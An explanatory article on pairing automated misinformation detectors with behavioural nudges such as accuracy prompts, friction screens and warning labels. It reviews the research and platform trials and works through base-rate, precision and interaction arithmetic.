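# Combining automated detection with behavioural nudges against misinformation

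## How a detector and a nudge work together

A hybrid system against misinformation uses software to pick out posts that may be false and changes what people see when they read or share one. TikTok introduced something close to this in February 2021. When someone taps "share" on a video flagged for unverified content, a second screen appears with the question "Are you sure you want to share this video?" and the buttons "cancel" and "share anyway". Northeastern University's *tiktok bytedance ltd*, a page on the company's moderation rules, records the wording.

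In a fully hybrid system, a detector, meaning software that scores or sorts posts, flags content, and a nudge changes how a choice looks to steer people without taking any option away. TikTok uses a screen as the nudge, but people do the flagging. The screen appears on videos that fact-checkers could not settle, while TikTok removes those they confirm as false. In TikTok's own test, people shared at a rate 24% lower and gave the flagged videos 7% fewer likes, as Hernandez (2021) reported for the company in *New prompts to help people consider before they share*.

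### From a post to its later spread

The detector first analyses a post's text, and sometimes also the account that posted it or the comments on it, and returns a risk score or category. The detector in *FakeSpotter* (2026) sorts texts into six bands, from very likely true to very likely misinformation. In a test set of 153 texts, the share that were false rose with each band: 9%, 32%, 36%, 56%, 85% and 88%.

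A platform needs a threshold score above which it acts. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more false posts but also wrongly flags more true ones. The rates for the six bands imply that 79 of the 153 texts were false. If an operator flagged only the top two bands, the system would catch 53 of those 79 and wrongly flag 8 true texts. Starting one band lower would catch 63 and wrongly flag 16. Recall, the share of false posts that the detector flags, would rise from 67% to 80%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are false, would fall from 87% to 80%. The false positive rate, the share of true posts that the detector wrongly flags, would double from 11% to 22%.

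When a post scores above the threshold, the platform has to show something, which could be a mild reminder for a middling score and a blunt label for a high one. The user may then cancel, continue, look for another source or ignore the message. Researchers measure different things when they record this response. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) lists, among others, the actual rate of sharing, people's answers when asked whether they would share ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and how accurate people think the post is. A warning can reduce sharing without changing belief. The paper attributes part of the disagreement over whether warnings work to the lack of a standard measure.

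Much of the research measures discernment, the gap between how much people believe or share true content and how much they believe or share false content. This helps researchers avoid mistaking general distrust for success, because a warning that makes people distrust everything equally will reduce the sharing of false posts without changing discernment.

The last link is later spread, because preventing a share also prevents the shares that would have followed from it. Suppose each sharing of a post leads on average to 0.8 further sharings. The whole cascade then averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sharings, counting the first. If a screen cuts onward sharing by 24% at each step, the 0.8 becomes 0.608 and the cascade shrinks to about 2.6 sharings, roughly half. This holds only if everyone in the cascade sees the screen and responds to it as the first people did. The same reduction applies to true posts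 that the detector flags by mistake. A late flag also does not affect sharing that has already happened.

### What the detectors respond to

All detectors in use respond to signals that tend to accompany falsehood, not to falsehood itself, and different kinds of detector respond to different signals.

A keyword rule flags any post that contains a listed word, so it detects a topic, which is only a loose guide to falsehood. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) covers posts on contested subjects such as migration, health and the war in Ukraine, from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The posts were collected mostly by searching for about 100 terms per language. Fact-checkers had drawn up the lists, and about half of the terms were ambiguous or had links to misinformation. Professional fact-checkers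 then judged a sample in which widely viewed posts were more likely to be selected. Of the posts they could class as false, credible or unverifiable, 20.1% were false or misleading on TikTok, 8.7% on X and 6.8% on YouTube. A rule that flagged every search hit would therefore have been wrong about four times in five on TikTok and more often elsewhere, though the lists were meant for collecting conversations and were not proposed as a detector.

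A learning algorithm trains a classifier by finding the features that distinguish examples people have marked as true from those marked as false. In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions*, Heuer (2025) reports that these features are commonly divided into four levels: word choice, grammar, meaning, and how the text hangs together as a whole. Heuer also reports the usual criticism that such systems capture correlations rather than causes. In practice, a classifier detects resemblance to the false posts in its training set, so its performance can drop when the subject changes.

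A third approach matches posts against earlier fact-checks. Denaux and Gomez-Perez (2020), in *Linked Credibility Reviews for Explainable Misinformation Detection*, built a system that measures how close a post is in meaning to claims that fact-checkers have reviewed, then estimates the post's stance, meaning whether it agrees with the claim or disputes it. The system was good at catching misinformation but too sceptical, with poor precision on accurate items. Denaux and Gomez-Perez attributed this largely to errors in the stance step and to the weights they gave to stance and similarity. For example, a post that repeats a rumour in order to debunk it is very close to the rumour in meaning, so a stance error can cause the system to flag the correction as misinformation. Matching also cannot detect a false claim that no fact-checker has reviewed yet.

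Large language models can detect misinformation without a training set built for the task. An operator writes a definition of misinformation, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and asks the model to classify each post and give a reason. The classifications depend heavily on the definition and on what the model learned about the subject in training. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models this way on Reddit posts about cancer, with zero to five examples of each class. The two they chose, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each had a recall of 0.98 on the test posts. A costlier model, GPT-5.5, did barely better on the combined score for precision and recall (0.896 at best, against 0.891 and 0.893 for the other two) and generally missed more of the false posts.

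### What the person sees

Nudges against misinformation come in three main forms, which depend on the detector to different degrees. An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether content is true, without judging any particular post. It needs no detector, though a detector can determine when it appears. Friction is an extra step that slows sharing, such as TikTok's second screen, and a platform can add it to every post or only some. A warning label marks a particular post as false, disputed or unverified. A detector or a person must first identify the post, so any mistakes the detector makes directly affect what readers are told. Labels can also affect how people judge the posts around them, because people may take the absence of a label as a sign of truth, which is called the implied truth effect.

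Training, which the literature often calls boosting, teaches people to judge content themselves, for instance through a short quiz with feedback. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of measures aimed at individuals, separates boosting from nudging for this reason and treats fact-checking and automated labels as two further categories. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, make the same distinction between accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider accuracy, and inoculation, a kind of training that teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques. A nudge acts at the moment of choice, whereas training, if its effect lasts, can also help people judge posts that no detector has scored and posts on platforms that run no detector.

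Few studies have tested friction at the moment of sharing, which is when TikTok's screen appears. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (Hartwig, Doell and Reuter, 2023) reviewed 163 publications containing 228 measures. Only 5 measures made sharing take more effort and only 6 acted at the moment of sharing, while 114 acted as people were reading. Most of the publications (100) used online experiments, and only 8 included a field study of natural behaviour.

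### Why join the two

Hartwig and colleagues describe the technical response to misinformation as two steps, detecting it and then deciding what to do with the result. Heuer interviewed 25 researchers from eight fields, then surveyed 34 misinformation experts about the proposals, and found that deletion, the bluntest option, was the most controversial. Detector error is a large part of the reason. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (2022) identifies two harms from such errors. True posts classed as misinformation may be unfairly censored, and false posts that the software misses may strengthen false beliefs. A nudge reduces the first harm because the true post stays up and readers with good reason to trust it can still share it.

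A detector could also make nudges more useful by reserving them for the posts where they matter most. Accuracy prompts improve discernment, both when people judge content and when they share it, according to the research summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), and labels and fact-checks lower belief in false stories, though often only modestly. Hartwig and colleagues likewise found that most of the publications that stated an effect size reported a small one. A platform can't easily make up for small effects by showing nudges constantly, because people respond less to a warning the more often they see it (habituation), and a confirmation screen before every share would be a nuisance.

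This reasoning is persuasive, but the word "hybrid" in the literature does not reliably refer to it. Zainudin, Mohamad Ali and colleagues, in *Intervention strategies for misinformation sharing on social media*, collected 139 articles published between 2013 and 2023 and mapped them by bibliographic coupling, a technique that links two articles when they cite the same works. They mapped only the 48 articles with at least ten citations, and these fell into four clusters:

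- cognition-based, with 14 articles, mostly on nudges, media literacy and inoculation
- automated-based, also with 14, on detection, fact-checking and platform policy
- information-based, with 11, on why people share and on models that predict sharing
- hybrid-based, with 9, on mixtures of the other approaches, mainly in health

The review clusters articles by shared references, so an article can land in a group for reasons that have little to do with its method, and the reviewers set aside two that did not fit their clusters. None of the hybrid studies they describe joins a detector to a nudge. One catalogues rumours about COVID-19 vaccines, another uses machine learning to analyse large amounts of online content, and a third is a public health agenda for research on social media. The closest to a combined measure is a Twitter experiment by Vraga and others that paired news literacy messages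 with corrections, but both parts were messages to people. The review ends by calling for work that combines AI with nudging, including in subjects beyond health. This suggests that the combination was still mostly a proposal in 2023, at least among the more cited articles.

### The arithmetic of rare falsehoods

How well a hybrid system can work depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are false. If 1% of 1,000,000 posts are false, there are 10,000 false posts and 990,000 true ones. A detector with a recall of 90% flags 9,000 of the false posts and misses 1,000. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49,500 true posts. Precision is then 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%, so about 85% of the warnings appear on true posts.

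This detector classifies about 95% of posts correctly, whereas *Truth in Text* (2025), a meta-analysis of 81 machine-learning detection methods, found a mean accuracy of 79.18%. But accuracy is close to useless as a measure here, because software that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% reduces the number of true posts flagged to 4,950 and raises precision to about 65%. Suppose that a warning cuts the sharing of every flagged post by 24%, the figure from TikTok's test, and that people would share each post once without warnings.

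| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| True posts flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 65% |
| False shares prevented | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| True shares lost | 11,880 | 1,188 |

With the first detector the platform loses 5.5 true shares for every false share it prevents. With the second it prevents nearly two false shares for every true one it loses. The 24% cancels out of this ratio, which depends only on precision *P*:

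true shares lost ÷ false shares prevented = (1 − *P*) ÷ *P*

A gentler nudge therefore does not improve the ratio. Deleting every flagged post would also lose 5.5 true shares for each false share prevented, only in larger numbers. The ratio would improve if people pressed "share anyway" more readily on true posts than on false ones. With the first detector, a nudge that cut shares of false posts by 24% would have to cut shares of true posts by less than about 4.4% to prevent more false shares than true ones. TikTok's figure covers flagged videos as a whole, so it cannot show whether people make that distinction. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since Hartwig and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and others in which credibility indicators from an AI steered people even when the AI was wrong.

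The 5.5 to 1 ratio looks less bad when the effects are given as proportions. With the first detector, the system removes 21.6% of all false shares and 1.2% of all true ones, which many people would accept. Discernment, measured as the gap in sharing rates, rises from zero to 20.4 percentage points with the first detector and 21.5 with the second. These results are almost the same, although the first detector puts ten times as many warnings on true posts. An experiment that reports only discernment can therefore miss most of the difference between a usable detector and a poor one. Many experiments make this problem worse by showing people roughly equal numbers of true and false items, which no real feed does.

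Precision depends on prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which comes from outside misinformation research, traces this result to Bar-Hillel's 1980 account of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how rare a thing is when judging the evidence for it. The result applies to the score bands above. In the FakeSpotter test, 88% of the texts in the top band were false, but so were about half of all the texts. If the detector scored true and false posts as it did in the test, on a feed where 1% of posts are false, only about 6% of the posts in the top band would be false. That figure is rough because it is based on 153 texts, but no plausible correction would bring it near 88%.

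Real base rates vary a lot between platforms. The lowest that Amarasinghe and colleagues found was 1.3%, on LinkedIn, compared with 20.1% on TikTok. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 19% at the LinkedIn rate and 82% at the TikTok rate. The base rates exclude posts unrelated to public affairs, such as those about sport and cooking, so the share of false posts in a whole feed would be lower.

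In the cancer study by Pessianzadeh and colleagues, two models' test results did not hold on a real platform. The team chose a test set that was 40% false because experts' time is scarce and random posts would have contained very little misinformation. They then ran the models on 133,813 real posts. GPT-4o flagged 2.19% of them and Gemini 3.0 Flash 2.75%, but they agreed on only 1.29%, or 1,730 posts. Another 3,153 posts were flagged by only one model. If both models caught 98% of false posts, as they had on the test set, they would have agreed on at least 96% of the false posts, and almost all of the 3,153 disputed flags would be mistakes. Otherwise, recall on ordinary posts was well below 98%. One cause of the gap is probably that the team built the test set from posts on which several models had already agreed, which left out many of the hard cases.

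In 32% of the posts that both models flagged, the writer was asking about a doubtful claim without endorsing it, and in another 20% the writer partly accepted and partly questioned a claim. The researchers advise against using such systems for moderation without human oversight. Putting a warning label on a frightened patient's question is a less serious mistake than deleting it, but someone who came for support still has to read the label.

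### Whether the whole exceeds its parts

A claim that two measures work better together needs a definition of "together". Let *Y* be the outcome, say the percentage of false posts that people go on to share. Call it *Y*₀ when people see neither measure, *Y*ₐ with measure A alone, *Y*ᵦ with measure B alone, and *Y*ₐᵦ with both. The effect of each arrangement is the drop it produces:

*E*ₐ = *Y*₀ − *Y*ₐ  *E*ᵦ = *Y*₀ − *Y*ᵦ  *E*ₐᵦ = *Y*₀ − *Y*ₐᵦ

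The interaction is *I* = *E*ₐᵦ − (*E*ₐ + *E*ᵦ). The two measures are additive if *I* is zero and sub-additive if it is negative. Their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects only if *I* is positive.

Suppose people share 10% of false posts with no measure in place, 8% with a warning label, 7% after training and 6% with both. The separate effects are 2 and 3 points and the joint effect is 4, so *I* is −1 and the pair is sub-additive. The combination is still the best of the four arrangements. An experimenter who tested only "neither" and "both" would find the 4-point effect but couldn't tell how much each measure contributed. Adding a label-only group would show that training contributes 2 points on top of the label, but not that it contributes 3 points by itself. Calculating *I* takes all four numbers, and a factorial trial provides them under the same conditions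 by testing each measure alone, both together and neither. If the missing number comes from another experiment, with other posts and other people, the interaction can't be separated from the other differences between the two studies.

Even a trial with all four groups can mislead in two ways. First, measures that do not interfere with each other can look sub-additive in percentage points. If two measures each cut sharing by 24%, and each works just as well alongside the other, 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%, of the sharing remains. That is a cut of 42%, less than the 48% that simple addition gives. Second, a trial that finds "no significant interaction" may have been too small to detect one. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a measure's average effect, so detecting an interaction half as large as that effect with the same statistical power takes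 sixteen times as many people.

Of the four groups (neither, detector alone, nudge alone and both), "detector alone" is the same as "neither", because a detector that flags posts without showing anyone anything cannot change what people do. It is more useful to compare the detector-triggered nudge with a nudge that appears on every post or, better, one that appears equally often but on randomly chosen posts. Any effect beyond that of the random nudge comes from the detection. Without such a group, a fall in the sharing of flagged posts could come from the detector's choice of posts or from an extra screen that would have slowed sharing on any post.

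## Accuracy reminders that need no detector

A hybrid system needs to outperform an accuracy prompt shown without a detector. The prompt costs little to run, can't mark a true post as false, and works on rumours absent from classifiers' training data. If the prompt alone achieves most of a hybrid's effect, adding a detector isn't worth the mistakes it would introduce. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have led much of the research on these prompts.

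### The inattention account

Pennycook and Rand argue that most people care about accuracy but are thinking about something else when they share. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines, half of them false. They asked one group whether each headline was accurate and another whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 6 points more willing to share the true ones. People were 19 points more willing to share headlines that fit their politics, and 10 points more likely to judge them accurate. For example, only 16% of Republicans believed a false headline about the arrest of migrants with suicide vests, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

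Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express the idea as a formula for the value a person expects from sharing a post *x*:

*U*(*x*) = −*a*₁*β*_F*F*(*x*) + *a*₂*β*₂*C*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₖ*β*ₖ*C*ₖ(*x*)

*F*(*x*) is how false the post is, and each *C* is another quality, such as humour or fit with the person's politics. Each *β* is how much the person cares about one of these qualities. The matching *a* is 1 if the person has that quality in mind and 0 if not, and a person can hold only a few qualities in mind at once. The higher *U* is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

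A hypothetical reader sees a false, funny story that flatters their party. They give accuracy a weight of 3, party 2 and humour 1, but can consider only two of these at once. If they consider party and humour, the story scores 2 + 1 = 3 and they share it. If they consider party and accuracy, it scores 2 − 3 = −1 and they probably don't. On this account, an accuracy prompt makes the reader more likely to consider accuracy (*a*₁ = 1) without changing how much they care about each factor (the *β* values).

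A prompt therefore has no effect on readers who believe the false story, because they judge *F*(*x*) to be zero. It relies on the reader's own judgement instead of a detector, and that judgement is more accurate than commonly assumed when people stop to use it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap.

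### What the survey experiments found

Pennycook and colleagues tested this account by asking some people to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before the sharing task began. In the first two experiments, discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times as large as in the control group. People became less willing to share false headlines and stayed as willing to share true ones. A third experiment added a group who rated how funny the headline was, and rating humour had no effect. The accuracy prompt also did not change how important people said accuracy was to them, which fits a shift of attention better than a change of values.

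The team also had some people rate the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. Comparing them with the control group, it attributed 51% of false-headline sharing to inattention, 33% to people believing the headline, and 16% to people sharing what they knew to be inaccurate. The 51% is probably an upper limit, because some people may have been reluctant to let researchers see them share a headline they had just called false.

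Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished studies, which removes the usual concern about publication bias, though all the evidence comes from one group. Prompts cut willingness to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. Discernment, the gap between sharing of true and false headlines, rose by 72%, but from a low base, going from about 5 to about 9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Rating a single headline cut false sharing by 8%, roughly a sixth of the reduction that the 51% estimate suggests is possible. Rating a headline combined with other prompts cut it by 16.5%, although this comparison is between different experiments.

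Prompts have effects of a similar size outside the United States. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, which covered more than 34,000 people, found that a prompt cut the sharing of false claims by 9.4%. The American Psychological Association, in its 2025 consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, judged the effect of prompts small. It also pointed out that in the 16-country study they did not help in countries where people were more inclined to believe the misinformation, which is what the formula predicts.

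### Replications and the dispute over politics

Other groups have found weaker evidence that these reminders work. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on COVID-19 headlines and found no significant effect with 701 participants (*p* = 0.67). They then recruited 882 more and found a small effect in the pooled data. The gap between sharing of true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. This is weak support, because the *p* value of 0.017 is uncorrected and the team had already tested the data once. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists mixed outcomes for two of the three attempts to repeat or re-analyse the original study.

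In the Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek speculated that the effect of accuracy prompts may fade and may depend on people's politics. Researchers who disagreed about the role of politics then tested it together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 people and analysed them in 70 ways. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses. But the effect of the single-headline exercise, the version researchers have tested most, differed significantly by partisanship. One side of the dispute had treated that exercise as a critical test.

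The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the effect fades. Across the eight experiments where Pennycook and Rand knew the order of the headlines, the effect was somewhat larger on the first four headlines than on the rest, but the decline was not statistically significant. A survey session is short, though, and Pennycook and Rand themselves say there is little reason to expect a shift in attention to last, so they propose repeating the prompt.

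A harder objection is that the inattention account assumes people already want to be accurate. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* found that motivating people to be accurate improved their judgement of true headlines and narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, also found that paying people improved their ability to tell true from false, whereas accuracy prompts had no significant effect on it.

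The null result for prompts fits Pennycook and Rand's account, because a task that asks people to judge accuracy has already drawn their attention to it. But it conflicts with the research summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, according to which prompts improve judgement as well as sharing. The result for payment is harder to reconcile with Pennycook and Rand's account. If money makes people better judges, they weren't trying as hard as they could, and attention alone doesn't explain that.

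### Reminders as advertisements

Survey experiments measure what people say they would share. To study actual sharing, Pennycook and colleagues sent a private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The message asked for an opinion on the accuracy of one non-political headline. Everyone received it, but on randomly chosen dates, so the team could compare recipients with users still waiting. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources that people shared rose by 4.8% on days when they would have posted. The change was in plain retweets, not in posts where people added their own words, as one would expect if careless sharing is the problem.

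*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and co-authors, 2024) tested the idea on a much larger scale. In early 2023, a team from Meta randomised 33,043,471 American Facebook users and replaced an average of 3.2 ads per person over three weeks with accuracy prompts, such as a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy. In the hour after the first prompt, the chance of sharing any misinformation fell by 1.8% across all users. It fell by 2.6% among the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation the week before, and did not change among everyone else. Over the full three weeks, the team found no significant effect in either group.

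On Twitter, researchers showed people about three accuracy prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 video ads so that people would not learn to ignore them. Across three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared dubious material, sharing of such material fell by 3.7% among everyone assigned to the ads. Only about 60% of them saw an ad, and the researchers estimate that sharing fell by 6.3% in that group. The effect did not weaken as the campaign went on.

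The prompts were placed without a detector, but some form of detection was used to determine who counted as a sharer of misinformation and what counted as sharing it.

| Trial | Who counted as a prior sharer | What counted as misinformation during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Anyone who shared a flagged post in the week before | Posts flagged by fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's classifier |
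| Twitter, first | Anyone who shared a link to one of 533 low-quality sites within eight days | Retweets linking to sites rated 0.70 or lower out of 1 |
| Twitter, second | Anyone who used one of 34 hashtags from a Canadian protest | Retweets with popular hashtags from the protest |
| Twitter, third | Anyone who wrote "deep state" or "deepstate" within two weeks | Retweets linking to sites rated 0.70 or lower out of 1 |

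These measures are loose. The third Twitter rule would also flag posts mocking the idea of a deep state. The second experiment counted hashtags, which aren't false claims, although the results were similar when the team counted links to low-quality sites instead. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller. If only 65 of every 100 flagged posts were false, and prompts had no effect on the rest, a 4% fall in false posts would be measured as 2.6%. The trials may also overstate the effect on false posts in general, because prompts work best on posts that look implausible, and a classifier may also detect those most easily.

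The Twitter result also depends on which experiments one counts. A fourth experiment, with 81,290 people who had shared links to low-quality sites in the past but not recently, found no effect, and neither did an analysis pooling all four. Lin and Pennycook reply that a prompt can only stop sharing that would otherwise have happened. The Facebook trial gives this some support, because the same split between recent sharers and others appeared within that one experiment. But this explanation means that the Twitter prompts, though they needed no detector to classify posts, worked only when the team first identified people who had recently shared links to low-quality sites.

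Neither trial found a significant fall in the sharing of other posts, but when falsehoods are rare, even a small fall could mean losing more true shares than the false ones prevented. Among prior sharers on Facebook, the number of misinformation posts fell by about 2.9% and other posts by about 0.6%, though the second change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a feed of 1,000,000 posts, 1% of them false and each shared once, those reductions would prevent about 290 false shares and lose about 5,800 true ones. The confidence interval for other posts runs from roughly 14,000 shares lost to 2,700 gained. Even with 33 million users, it is therefore unclear whether a prompt prevents more true shares than false ones.

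The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which rates measures that platforms could adopt, calls the evidence for accuracy prompts "convincing" and cites a reduction of about 6%. That figure is the top of the range and applies to people who had recently shared dubious material and whom the ads reached. Reach can be far lower than 60%. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports field studies on Twitter in which only about 7.5% of the people targeted saw the material. At that rate, a 6% effect would average less than half a percent across everyone targeted. An ad is easy to scroll past, unlike Facebook's warning before resharing. Hause Lin, in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, argues that prompts could have a much larger effect if they reached more people for longer.

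### Adding information about the post

A platform could try to strengthen an accuracy prompt by first sorting posts, most simply by type. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested this with 1,524 Americans, who scrolled through a feed of mostly social posts mixed with true and false news. One group saw the feed as it was, a second rated a headline's accuracy first, and a third rated a headline and then saw purple borders around all the news. The borders showed people where accuracy mattered without identifying which stories were false.

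The prompt alone raised discernment by 1.7 percentage points and cut the sharing of false news by 8.8%, close to the figure from single-headline surveys, without affecting engagement with social posts. Adding the borders did not improve discernment further, but it raised sharing and liking of both true and false news and lowered engagement with social posts. Averaged over the two treated groups, false sharing fell by only 3.5%. If the groups were about equal in size, people who saw both measures shared roughly 2% more false news than people who saw neither. Their discernment still improved because their sharing of true news rose by more. The experiment had no group with borders alone, so it can't show whether the two measures interfered with each other. It does suggest that a signal that draws attention to news without distinguishing true from false can undo a prompt's main benefit. The researchers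 also suggested showing people a rating task when they are about to see low-quality content, a hybrid system that would need a way to detect quality.

Another option is to include a crude detection rule in the message for people to apply themselves. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), researchers told high school students that positive stories are more likely to be misinformation. The students became less willing to share false stories, a relatively large effect, and slightly less willing to share true ones.

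*Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation* (2024) tested a more forceful appeal, which explicitly asked people to help solve the misinformation problem and drew on research into why bystanders fail to step in. Over three experiments, willingness to share false posts fell by 0.2 of a point on a six-point scale, but it also fell for true, harmless posts and for posts that nobody had checked. The ordinary accuracy nudge, also tested in the third experiment, did not reduce the sharing of false posts. A detector could keep the stronger appeal away from most true posts.

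Direct comparisons suggest that labels can improve sharing more than accuracy reminders do. *Combating misinformation*, a trial of nine measures with 33,233 Americans, found that many kinds of measure improve discernment. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026) found that warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of what people shared, while accuracy prompts brought "only subtle benefits". By their analysis, labels change a person's first inclination to share, and tips make people process the content better and decide more cautiously. The ranking isn't universal. The Prosocial Design Network cites a large study on Facebook Messenger in which nudges reduced people's intention to share misinformation and fact-check labels did not. Labels will also work less well on a platform that relies on a detector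 than they did in the experiment, because researchers who choose the headlines can put every label on the right one.

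## Warnings before sharing on Facebook and TikTok

A platform that warns people about particular posts has to find those posts first, often while people are already sharing them. Facebook and TikTok have each shown people a warning after they press "share" but before the post is shared, and both companies have published results from live tests. Both use software to help pick the posts, but neither relies on it to judge whether an uncertain claim is true.

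### Which posts trigger Facebook's screen

Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, describe the system they built at Facebook. Tapping "Share" in the News Feed normally opens a window where users can add their own words to the post. For certain kinds of post, a screen appears first, with a short message and two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". "Continue" opens the usual window. "Go back", or tapping anywhere outside the screen, cancels the share.

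Facebook already removed posts that broke its rules and ranked low-quality posts lower, but users could not see when the company had lowered a post's rank. Some posts fit neither category, such as unconfirmed rumours, out-of-date articles and posts that many users had reported. The company's own research found that users wanted it to do more about harmful content and also wanted to judge information for themselves. A warning that people can click past partly meets both wishes.

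Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues give four examples of posts that trigger the screen:

| Type of post | What Facebook has to establish | Who has judged the claim |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | The post mentions the subject | Nobody |
| Vaccines | The post mentions the subject | Nobody |
| Outdated news | The article is more than 90 days old | Nobody |
| Confirmed misinformation | Fact-checkers have rated the article | Outside fact-checkers |

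Facebook's COVID-19 message begins "This post mentions COVID-19" and points to the company's information page on the disease, so it is accurate whether the post is true or false. A label that calls a post false can turn out to be wrong, particularly when the evidence is still changing. Green, Gully and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence-Based Misinformation Interventions*, note that Facebook once treated claims that the coronavirus was human-made as a violation of its rules and later reversed the decision. However, a message based on the topic also interrupts people who are sharing accurate posts.

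### The COVID-19 test

The published experiment covers only the COVID-19 screen. The team randomly split users into two equal groups. In one group, people who tried to share a link about COVID-19 saw the screen, which also gave basic facts about the website behind the link. The other group shared as usual.

Facebook found the links with a multilingual regular expression, a rule that matches set patterns of characters in text. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues report that it sorted posts correctly by topic 98% of the time. A health ministry's advice and an advertisement for a fake cure would both trigger the screen. If one COVID-19 link in twenty was false, about 95% of the screens would have appeared on links that weren't false.

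Even for finding the topic, an accuracy of 98% is hard to interpret without precision and recall, which the team doesn't give.

People who saw the screen cancelled 45.82% of their attempts to share. They pressed "Go back" in 4.51% of attempts and tapped outside the screen in 41.31%. Many people close pop-ups by tapping outside them, and on phones this screen was a panel at the bottom of the display, which left plenty of room to tap. Some of those who tapped outside it probably changed their minds, but others may have expected the share to go ahead or touched the wrong place.

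The cancellation rate also doesn't measure the screen's effect, because some people who tap "Share" never finish sharing anyway. The team doesn't report how often this happened in the control group. Suppose it happened 30% of the time, and that people who would have dropped out anyway did so at the warning screen. Of every 100 attempts, 70 would have ended in a share without the screen, compared with 54 with it. Sharing would have fallen by about 23%, half the cancellation rate.

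The second outcome was how often people saw posts that fact-checkers had already rated as misinformation. Views fell by these amounts relative to the control group:

| | All views | Views of confirmed misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All links | −0.44% | −5.25% |
| Health links | −1.53% | −12.90% |

Across all links, views of misinformation fell about twelve times as much as views overall, although the rule for placing the screen did not depend on whether a link's content was true. People may have been more willing to give up on a doubtful link, helped by the details about its website. Misinformation may also depend more on sharing for its reach, so that any obstacle to sharing reduces its views more than those of other content. COVID-19 may also have been a more common subject in misinformation than in links generally. The message helped if people were weighing up each link, but otherwise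 a screen with no message might have worked as well. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues did not compare the screen with a plain confirmation box or with the same screen on randomly chosen links, so they cannot separate these explanations.

The screen reduces views of misinformation by a larger percentage than views of other links, but it may prevent more views of other links in total. Suppose confirmed misinformation made up 1% of link views. Out of 1,000,000 views, the screen would prevent 4,400, of which 525 would be of misinformation and 3,875 of other links, or about 7 for each misinformation view. The two numbers would be equal if misinformation made up about 4.2% of all link views, or about 5.9% of views of health links. The real balance is better than this calculation suggests, because some of the other views would have been of false posts that no fact-checker had rated. How much better depends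 on the effect on true posts, which the team doesn't report.

The 5.25% fall is larger than the 1.8% fall that Meta later measured with accuracy prompts shown as ads, but the ads trial measured the chance of sharing misinformation, not views of it.

### Onward spread

The fall in views is hard to interpret because the team assigned the screen to individual viewers at random and compared what the two groups saw. Cancelling a share mainly changes what a person's friends see, and random assignment spreads those friends across both groups.

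Suppose an experiment gives the screen to half of all users, who then share 20% fewer false links. Everyone has friends in both halves, so everyone sees about 10% fewer false links from friends. Comparing the two groups would therefore show no effect on how many false links people see. If Facebook gave the screen to everyone, the reduction would be 20%. If each group contained only 1% of users, everyone would see just 0.2% fewer false links from friends, and the two groups would again see the same reduction.

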